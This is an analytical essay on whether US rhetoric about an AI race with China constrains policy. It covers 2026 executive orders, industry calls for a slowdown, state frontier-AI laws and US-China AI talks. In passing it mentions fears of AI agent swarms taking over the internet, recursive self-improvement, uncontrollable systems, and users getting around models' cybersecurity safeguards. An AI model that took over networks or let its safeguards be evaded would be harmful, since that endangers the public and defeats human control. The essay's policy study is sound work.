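The order came back in less than two weeks. Transformer credits its revival to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. David Sacks had led the attempt to stop the order. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who opposed it, called the signing "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" and said it surprised him.

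*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Besides the voluntary tests, Trump ordered a clearinghouse through which agencies, technology companies and operators of infrastructure such as hospitals and power plants would find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly, had partly inspired the May draft.

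Lobbying explains the cancellation better than entrapment does, and Kahn reported it that way at the time. If Trump's race talk had bound him in May, it should still have bound him in June, because his earlier speeches were still on record and neither China's position nor the voters had changed much in 12 days. The balance among his advisers had changed. Race talk may still have helped Sacks's side get the testing window cut from 90 days to 30.

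There is also little sign that signing hurt Trump politically. Sacks tried to justify the change by presenting the final version as a victory for his own side, but a leader in real trouble would have to do much more.

Later in June the administration went much further and banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that the White House had to use export control law because there was no AI safety law. Keeping two of the country's best models off the market was a deliberate slowdown of the US side, yet it doesn't seem to have led anyone to accuse Trump of losing the race on purpose. It helped that the target was Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months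 and had few friends there.

The administration also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. American stockbrokers already have one, FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the draft stalled. Trump does not seem to have publicly tied the delay to China, and he had never publicly endorsed the idea, so none of the signs of entrapment appears. The split between Sacks's allies and Bessent's, or ordinary disagreement about who would run the new body, could explain the delay without race language.

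### The September 2026 call to slow down

Interest in a slowdown had been growing all summer. In early June Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause because it restricts agreements among competitors.

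In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One of the supporters, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, worried that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that American labs and policymakers had that fear. A president also has reasons to dislike a slowdown that have nothing to do with China, as the same article put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 percent.

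On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay saying that the industry had to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. According to Garekar and Stanciuc, the essay contained four main proposals:

- Anthropic would give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.
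- Washington would grant an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety.
- Democratic governments would agree on common safety standards.
- They would also negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China.

Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitments without waiting for a waiver. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated support.

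Both Amodei and Altman had used race language themselves. Abiri quotes Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In May 2025 Altman asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Critics could have used these statements to accuse them of inconsistency, but the best-known attacks on them were about their motives. The CEOs also had a fairly good answer to that charge, since Amodei's proposal included talks with China.

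On September 13, at Trump's resort in Ireland, a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He allowed that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who he said were talking about things that would not happen.

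Trump went further the next day in a live phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump called the warnings a hoax and said robots were not going to take over the world. On social media, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

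Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's science council, took a different position, telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But he opposed an antitrust waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected an approval process for new models, arguing that companies already had to worry about lawsuits over defective products.

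House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to bring industry leaders together for one big meeting and said there was no need to panic. Hakeem Jeffries, the top House Democrat, called for decisive action and cited the CEOs in support. The Associated Press noted that neither gave concrete steps. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

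Within about a week of the CEOs' remarks, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

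Trump still opposed a slowdown after having dinner with Amodei on September 27. He argued that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026). Meanwhile, the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

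### Was Trump bound by his earlier words?

Race language probably did not entrap Trump, at least in September. A leader is entrapped only if he would otherwise choose a different policy, and nothing suggests that Trump wanted a slowdown. The draft order and guest list from May had no equivalent in September, when Trump called the whole problem a hoax. If he had privately agreed with Amodei but felt unable to say so, he would have had no reason to ridicule him and could have stopped at the line about China.

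The timing also suggests that Trump believed what he said about the race. Stanciuc reports that on September 10, two days before Amodei's essay appeared, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction and talked about the American lead. Nobody was reminding him of past promises at the time. Democrats had used his race language against him over chip sales, but his opponents did not do so in September. They wanted him to slow down, and quoting his promises to win would have helped the case against slowing down.

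Trump was signing orders about AI leadership in 2019, so he might have come to believe the US was in an AI race with China by repeating the claim, as in some of Jack Snyder's cases of blowback. He might also have believed it all along. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, but neither would be entrapment.

The strongest evidence against entrapment is Sacks's reply. He had warned that voluntary testing could give China the lead, yet he told the makers of America's best models that he would support their decision to slow down. If speed decides the race, a voluntary slowdown by these companies would hurt America as much as one the government ordered. Sacks may have been calling their bluff, but someone afraid of appearing soft on the race would hardly have dared them to slow down.

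David Sacks's reply makes more sense if he mainly objects to government approval of AI models. He had raised that objection in August, when he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Neither the cartel argument nor the product liability argument depends on a claim about China.

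Johnson is a more plausible case of entrapment than Trump. He wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away" but also warned about losing the edge over China. He may, however, sincerely want both safety measures and a lead over China.

We can't tell from this episode what would happen if Trump changed his mind. The June order suggests he could sign something modest and call it a way of winning the race. A mandatory slowdown would be much harder to describe that way, so he would need another explanation, such as new evidence of danger or a Chinese promise to slow down too.

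### Abiri's argument, and the states that regulated anyway

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, goes beyond entrapment to argue that the race frame leads governments to give up regulation, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In his account, once officials describe AI as a matter of national survival, a choice among several reasonable options becomes a test of loyalty, and light regulation seems like the only patriotic one. Each country then holds back on rules because its rivals might not adopt them. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", in which every country is less safe because all of them are racing.

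Abiri thinks the sacrifice makes sense only under three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow innovation considerably, and that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. He rejects all three. On the last, he argues that weak rules help propagandists and hackers in the near term, put biological weapons within reach of small groups later, and encourage companies in the long run to deploy systems that nobody can control.

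His description fits the federal government fairly well. Trump revoked Biden's safety order and tried to stop states from writing their own, with the race as a main justification each time. The description fits the states badly. Three of them have passed laws on frontier AI while official race language was at its strongest:

- **California.** In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*.
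- **New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which is similar, in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state laws. Her signature was close to open defiance.
- **Illinois.** In May 2026 the legislature passed SB 315, which adds outside audits. The auditors check whether a company is following its own safety plan.

California was the first state to regulate AI, even though it had the most AI business to lose. Each later law kept or added to California's requirements.

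Abiri could reply that the states made a less visible concession by settling for weaker laws. SB 1047 would have let California sue developers over catastrophic harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing. Race talk may have limited how strict a law could pass. But China was not Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047, and companies had plenty of commercial reasons to prefer SB 53.

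The state laws are stronger evidence against Abiri's claim than against the claim about entrapment. Governors have no army or foreign policy, and few voters expect them to beat China. A governor can therefore sign a safety law without breaking any promise about the race, while a president might not be able to. If race language traps anyone, it should trap federal politicians, which is consistent with Congress having passed no law on frontier safety.

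Congress has reasons besides the race with China for not regulating AI. The Associated Press observed that even narrow attempts to set rules have failed over the years, and took this as evidence that Congress is reluctant to regulate technology companies. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have auditors judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, which is more than Illinois requires of auditors. In exchange, the federal government would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

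Transformer called it the best AI safety bill yet but expected it to fail. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, many safety groups opposed the preemption, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption too narrow. None of these obstacles is about China. Amodei has also complained that politics is slow in general, comparing political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

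Abiri also blurs the line between being trapped by the race frame and using it. He says the sacrifice persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories. If so, both groups are getting what they want from the frame, which means the politicians are not trapped by it.

### The best case that rules cost the lead

People who say that rules make America lose its lead have a better case than Abiri allows, because the lead is small. Transformer reports that in 2026 the safety group Neo Research put DeepSeek's v4 Pro roughly three to six months behind the Western frontier. A 30-day wait is between a sixth and a third of that gap. Even if research continues during the wait, a company can't earn money from a model or learn from its users until the model is released.

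Thierer argues that state AI laws become a burden as they accumulate. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in less than five months of 2025. A company might manage any one of them, but 50 sets of definitions and paperwork would be much harder to handle, especially for a founder who cannot afford lawyers. Thierer thinks Europe ruined its own technology sector in this way. He also points to Democrats who share some of his worries, such as Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who criticised the "complex compliance regime" in an AI law he had signed and later endorsed a federal moratorium.

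State laws have a further weakness. The federal government can try to offset an American delay by bargaining with China for a Chinese one (the *c* in the earlier formula), but California and New York can't, so any delay they cause reduces the US lead by its full length.

Another fear is that small rules will grow into larger ones. Ball thought the June order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". By October, Conner was describing the arrangement as de facto licensing, so Ball's worry was reasonable. Abiri's own account of China also supports this side. In 2023 Beijing dropped blanket licensing from its draft rules for generative AI, and Reuters reported that Beijing wanted to support the industry. Beijing regulates AI heavily, but it evidently also thought some rules were too burdensome.

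These arguments are more persuasive against a patchwork of broad laws, or against mandatory licensing, than against the frontier AI laws that states have passed. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 follow the same basic model and target a few very large developers rather than small startups. Most of the 1,000 bills never became law. Europe also had less venture capital and a more fragmented market long before it regulated AI. The single national standard that Thierer proposes could still be strict, as Obernolte and Trahan's draft shows.

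No one appears to have measured how long any of these laws has delayed an American developer. Abiri relies heavily on evidence from environmental regulation, and a review he cites found that its effects on competitiveness are generally small. Findings about cars and power plants may not apply to AI, an industry in which three months is a long time.

### The cases compared

| Case | Outcome | Role of race language | Strongest rival explanation |
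|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Newsom vetoed it | Minor; opponents mentioned competitiveness and security | Protecting California's AI industry |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Central to the case for it, and it failed | States' rights, child safety and musicians |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Trump signed it | Main justification; matched what he wanted | Belief in light regulation |
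| Order on testing frontier AI, May–June 2026 | Trump cancelled, then signed a weaker version | His stated reason for cancelling; closest case to entrapment | Lobbying and a split among advisers |
| Draft order for a self-regulatory body, 2026 | Stalled | None visible | The same split among advisers |
| Call for a slowdown, September 2026 | Trump refused; Sacks rejected antitrust relief | Trump's main argument, but not Sacks's | Trump thinks the danger is a hoax |
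| State frontier laws, 2025–2026 | California and New York enacted theirs; the Illinois legislature passed one | Failed to stop them | Governors answer for their states, not for the race |

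## Race language and agreements with China

Research on peacemaking suggests that leaders known for toughness suffer less political damage when they deal with an enemy, an effect called the hawk's advantage. The usual example is Richard Nixon, who had built his career on anti-communism and lost little popularity when he visited Beijing in 1972. If the same is true of AI, a president who has spent years promising to beat China could find it easier to make an agreement with China.

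### Why the same offer costs a dove more

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), work out the logic for arms control treaties, which need two-thirds of the Senate. In their model a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military, and its rival spends a share *r*. A politician's satisfaction with the result is

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *h* × *m* / (*m* + *r*).

The first part is what the country has left for other purposes. The second is its share of whatever the two countries are competing over, multiplied by *h*, the weight the politician gives to that competition. Hawks have a higher *h* than doves.

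Suppose both countries spend 25 percent, and a treaty would bring both down to 20 percent. With invented values of *h*, the formula gives these results for three American politicians:

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president (*h* = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Senator with the deciding vote (*h* = 1) | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| Hawkish president (*h* = 1.44) | 1.47 | 1.52 | 1.44 |

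The senator, a hawkish president and a dovish president all gain from a treaty that both countries keep. If the rival cheats, the senator and the hawk are worse off than with no treaty, but the dove still gains slightly, because the dove wanted to spend less on the military anyway. A dove would therefore sign whether or not the rival could be trusted, so the senator, who knows less about the rival than the president does, learns nothing about the rival from a dove's signature. A hawk signs only when the rival is likely to comply, so the senator can support a treaty that a hawk has signed.

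A dovish president can still win the vote by getting an endorsement from a senator who specialises in defence. Such senators tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and they want a concession in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. This extra concession is called the ratification premium.

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties with Moscow. The Senate approved Nixon's first agreements on strategic arms by 88 votes to 2, and no senator voted against George W. Bush's treaty of 2002. Jimmy Carter nearly won support for his own treaty with higher defence spending, but a series of crises made senators trust the Soviet Union less, and he withdrew it in 1980. Barack Obama won approval for New START by 71 votes to 26 after agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Even then, only 32 percent of the Republicans who voted supported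 it.

These cases can't isolate the effect of a leader's reputation. Both doves were Democrats, and Republican senators may have wanted to deny them a victory, which in the model has the same effect as hawkishness. Over the whole period since 1945, the Senate did not approve Democratic presidents' treaties at a significantly lower rate than Republican presidents' treaties, but the two parties' presidents differed in how much they had to concede to win approval.

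Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can vary the same president's reputation between versions of a story. Mattes and Weeks ran several for *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) and found that hawks were better placed at home than doves to start a reconciliation with a foreign enemy. One explanation is that voters who see a hawk offer peace conclude that the policy must be sound. Another is that they decide the hawk is more moderate than they had thought, while a dove who makes the same offer only confirms their suspicions.

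### From missiles to AI

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a moratorium on new American data centres whatever China does, so a wary colleague could not take his support for a joint slowdown as evidence that China would comply. President Trump opposes any slowdown, so he would presumably sign an agreement for one only if he expected China to comply.

For an agreement with China, the earlier rule that a measure's benefit (*B*) must exceed its direct cost plus the audience cost (*C* + *A*) needs another term:

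*B* > *C* + *A* − *H*,

where *H* is the support a leader keeps or gains because people trust a hawk to make the deal. An agreement with a benefit of 10, a direct cost of 7 and an audience cost of 5 fails without *H*. If *H* is 3, the total cost drops to 9 and the president can go ahead. If *H* is larger than *A*, the president's race talk has made the agreement easier than silence would have.

Which of the two effects is larger probably depends on how precise the earlier words were. In the experiments on audience costs, a president makes a specific threat and doesn't carry it out, while in those on hawks, the president only has a reputation for toughness. A promise to "win" the AI race is so vague that it mostly gives the speaker such a reputation. A pledge never to sign an AI agreement with Beijing would work more like a specific threat.

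The hawk's advantage helps only a leader who wants an agreement. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, the most hawkish presidents sign nothing, because the smallest cut the rival would accept is larger than any they are willing to make. A hawk's offer may also be less convincing abroad. In two surveys in 2021, about 4,600 Americans read about a future Russian leader closing military bases in the Arctic, and they generally thought the gesture less sincere if he had a reputation as a hawk. Chinese officials could have the same doubts about Trump.

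### What Biden and Xi agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI near San Francisco on November 15, 2023. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. Press reports had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, but neither government announced one.

Critics in Congress mostly attacked other parts of Xi's visit. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, demanded the names of companies that had paid for their executives to dine with Xi. Biden had also tightened the chip controls four weeks earlier, which made it hard to accuse him of giving away the American lead. This looks a little like a ratification premium, in which toughness on chips makes safety talks easier to defend. But Biden's administration wanted the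 controls for their own sake, and the talks did not need a Senate vote.

The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials told reporters in advance that their technology controls were not negotiable, and Chinese officials protested against the controls at the meeting. The delegations were also badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

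The mismatch reflected different ideas about the talks' purpose. Chinese officials saw them as a way to steady the whole relationship, rather like earlier climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

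On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. This was the most specific thing the two governments had said together about AI, and it drew little criticism in Washington. A month later, Congress endorsed much the same principle in its annual defence act.

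The Lima statement is a poor test of entrapment, though. Biden was about to leave office and had no election to face. He also gave up nothing, because the Pentagon had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the statement didn't require any American company to delay a model.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 at a tense moment. In the weeks before, his administration had sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a California mayor of acting as an illegal Chinese agent, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*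 (2026).

The leaders nonetheless agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced this on May 19 in a statement on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. He called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to work together to develop and govern the technology. Two days earlier, the White House summary *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) had described the aim as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

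Conservatives who follow China closely were unimpressed by the summit but not outraged. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that it had produced few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged. The paper predicted that future contacts would focus on "managing tensions, testing commitments, and limiting risks". For a think tank on the American right, this comes close to endorsing talks with modest aims.

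Two days after Guo's announcement, Trump cancelled the signing of his order on voluntary AI testing, citing the American lead. If race language had bound him, talking to China about AI should have been at least as hard as letting American officials test American models, yet he agreed to the talks. The obvious difference is that companies and some of his own advisers had lobbied against the tests, which, unlike the talks, threatened to delay model releases.

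By July the two governments were planning to meet before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cites a Reuters report that this would be their first dialogue on AI under Trump.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month. Bessent had attributed the talks to the American lead, so each side could describe them as a sign that it was winning. That makes it easier for both to agree to talks, though it also makes concessions harder to get.

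### Washington, September 2026

The September summit produced the most concrete agreement so far. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent worked on setting up a communication channel for AI incidents the weekend before Xi arrived. Stan (2026) wrote in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American officials proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

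A direct communication channel between Washington and Beijing could help if, for instance, an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese bank's network. Chinese officials might think Washington had ordered the attack. A quick message could persuade them not to retaliate, much as the Cold War hotline was meant to prevent an accidental war. Both countries would benefit regardless of which is ahead in AI, and neither would have to slow its AI development.

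The governments announced the result separately, and their accounts differ. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight items.

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
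| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Trump had begun using the term that month, including in a speech to the United Nations. China kept writing "AI". Asked about the difference, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

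The new name may confuse people, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers use it only for systems that far surpass people. An American who hears about a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could reasonably think the two governments are negotiating over the most dangerous future systems, when they have agreed to exchange views about all kinds of AI.

The president's use of "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI also undercuts Mark Beall's argument about two races, which is one of the better ways out of the race frame. The argument depends on keeping superintelligence separate from ordinary AI, so a politician who wants to use it now has to explain that the president was referring to ordinary AI.

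### How Washington reacted

Kratsios defended the deal almost at once. He wrote on X that the United States was committed to diplomacy on super intelligence, but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reported. He was presumably worried about how some people would take the agreement, so his quick defense is a mild version of one sign of entrapment, that a leader who departs from the race frame has to work to justify it. But the charge he was guarding against was about global governance, not the race. He promised that no world body would govern American AI, which matters to people who distrust the United Nations whether or not they have thought about a race.

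Berkowitz noted the tension with Trump's earlier statement that beating China was the main thing that matters in AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) called the summit more pomp than substance, and CBS News found no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from getting worse. No prominent Republican seems to have accused Trump of deliberately losing the race, even though he had refused the AI companies' request for a slowdown less than two weeks earlier, citing China as one reason.

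A determined opponent could have used China's account of the agreement against Trump. He agreed to build a relationship with China based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", in the Chinese ministry's wording. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, then explained that fairness means rejecting zero-sum games and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). But American policy since January 2025 has been to seek global AI dominance. If a Democratic president had accepted the same words, Republicans on the House China committee would probably have quoted Wang's explanation at a hearing to criticize the agreement.

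The deal itself was also hard to attack. Nobody had defined which incidents would count or what each side would have to report, so critics could not point to anything America had given up.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. In his speech there, Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. He said "we have to be careful" with the technology but called it "almost completely good", CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reported. Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

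While in China, Trump warned that regulation could destroy AI's potential. That argument would apply just as well if China had no AI industry.

On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how much further. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to pressing a button when a computer recommends it.

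Bessent also said that rivalry would not affect the agreement, because "there's nothing to do with competition" in a rule that a human must take part in launching a major operation. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In effect, he treated the agreement as separate from the race. This framing is useful to a politician who wants to cooperate without retracting anything, but it implies that whatever does affect competition, such as how fast companies train new models, is not open to negotiation.

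Bessent presented an AI agreement with Xi as one of the main achievements of the trip at a very bad time politically, when Congress was furious about chip sales and the Nvidia spying scandal. Most of the criticism that month was about hardware and espionage. That week's tighter chip rules may have given him political cover, as extra defence spending once did for arms control treaties. However, the scandal is enough to explain the rules, so the administration need not have intended them as cover.

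### Why the agreements stayed modest

From 2023 to 2026, American presidents agreed with Xi to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep humans involved in the use of force. None of these steps slows down a company in either country, so the two delays that affect the American lead, to American developers (*d*) and to Chinese developers (*c*), have both stayed at about zero.

Race language may explain this limit, even though it did not prevent the talks. If a president agreed to slow training, or to hold back certain models until both sides had tested them, critics could say he had given up the lead. Nobody has tried such an agreement, so the strength of that criticism is unknown. Officials of both parties have behaved as if such subjects were off limits. Biden's negotiators ruled out discussing chip controls before the Geneva talks began, and Bessent separated the November agreement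 from anything to do with competition.

Lack of interest explains Trump's caution at least as well, since a president who calls the danger a hoax has no reason to bargain over it. His administration is also hostile to international rules in general. Stan reported that it asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, although most G20 members are not rivals in any AI race. This pattern does not fit well with the idea that talk of China has trapped him. A president worried about looking soft on Beijing should be more comfortable making rules with allies than dealing with Xi, but Trump has been more willing to deal with Xi.

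Distrust would limit cooperation even if American politicians had never talked of a race. Washington accuses Chinese firms of stealing AI models and enabling cyberattacks, and Beijing sees the chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. Wang said in September that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". Each government has reasons to suspect the other would use a safety agreement to catch up or pull ahead.

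The distrust is harder to overcome because limits on AI are difficult to verify. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. To check a limit on AI training, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips a country has, where they are and what they are being used for. A government could also hide a forbidden training run among thousands of ordinary ones. A promise of human involvement is even harder to check, because an outsider can't see who or what made a decision inside a command centre. This may be one reason the two governments could agree on it so readily.

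The same difficulty weakens the hawk's advantage. A senator can trust a hawkish president who signs a missile treaty because the president knows more than the Senate about whether the rival will comply. With an AI agreement, the president may not know either. Trump could sell a joint slowdown to Republicans more easily than Sanders could, but his confidence in Chinese compliance would be weaker evidence than Nixon's confidence in Soviet compliance was.

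These explanations differ in importance for the two presidents. Biden took the risks seriously but got only one day of talks and a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons. Distrust and his administration's refusal to negotiate over chip controls explain most of that. Trump had more political freedom and used it to get more meetings and an emergency channel. He seems not to have wanted much else. Race language is a plausible reason why neither tried for more, but in both cases another explanation would have been enough on its own.

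No president has yet held back from a binding agreement with China despite wanting one and having some way to check China's compliance. Such a case would be a clearer test of whether race language constrains policymakers.

### What Chinese audiences hear

American race language may also weaken advocates of AI safety in China. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could itself make cooperation on safety harder. The same argument could apply in Beijing, where officials and scientists who want stronger safeguards have to persuade colleagues who want speed. When an American president announces a policy of dominance, those colleagues can say that America will exploit any pause. Chinese safety advocates then have trouble answering them, just as American ones have trouble answering "but China won't slow down".

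The argument is plausible, and there is some evidence for it. Asia Times described commentators who treated an American offer to discuss AI risks as a move in the race and expected tighter controls to follow. In that climate, a Chinese official who urged Beijing to take the offer at face value could look naive.

Other evidence points the other way. Xi called for human control of AI in both September and November 2026, after almost two years of American talk about dominance. If that talk had discredited AI safety in Beijing, he would probably not keep raising it. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University, describes the May meeting as bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework, even as competition intensified.

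Xi's speeches are not a reliable guide to who is winning arguments inside the Chinese government. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that would restrain the country ahead, and calls for cooperation appeal to the many countries that belong to neither camp. The effect of American words is also hard to separate from the effect of American actions. Chip controls hurt Chinese companies directly, and they would give Chinese hawks a strong argument even if American officials announced them mildly. To isolate the effect of the words, researchers would need records of what Chinese officials said to one another before and after a particular American speech, and those records are not public.

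*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had first made an explicit threat to use force. So Chinese leaders can face something like an audience cost, meaning public disapproval for retreating from a stated position, although voters cannot remove them.

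But respondents approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. They also thought better of a government that justified restraint by pointing to future success. If these results carry over to AI, vague talk about technological leadership should bind Chinese leaders very little. They could present a joint slowdown as a pause on the way to success, much as an American president could claim that safety is part of winning.

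*Can China Back Down?* (2018), by Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, is similarly hopeful. They asked Chinese respondents about a leader who backs down in a military crisis, and gave some of them a justification, such as China's identity as a peaceful nation or mediation by the United Nations. Some justifications reduced public opposition to the retreat. Nationalism at home may therefore constrain Beijing less than its diplomats sometimes suggest when they want a concession.

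Both studies concern territory, and Chinese schools and media have taught people to remember past humiliations over it. AI probably stirs weaker feelings, so retreat should be easier still. But people in an authoritarian country may hide their disapproval from a survey, and the audience that matters most to Xi may be other senior officials, whom nobody can survey. Many Chinese people also see export controls as an attempt to keep their country down, so AI now stirs some of the same feelings as a territorial dispute.

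If Chinese leaders can easily drop a public position, it is easier for them both to accept an agreement and to abandon it later. By Fearon's logic, a promise from Xi to slow Chinese AI would then be hard to believe, so an American president would need another way to know whether China had kept it.
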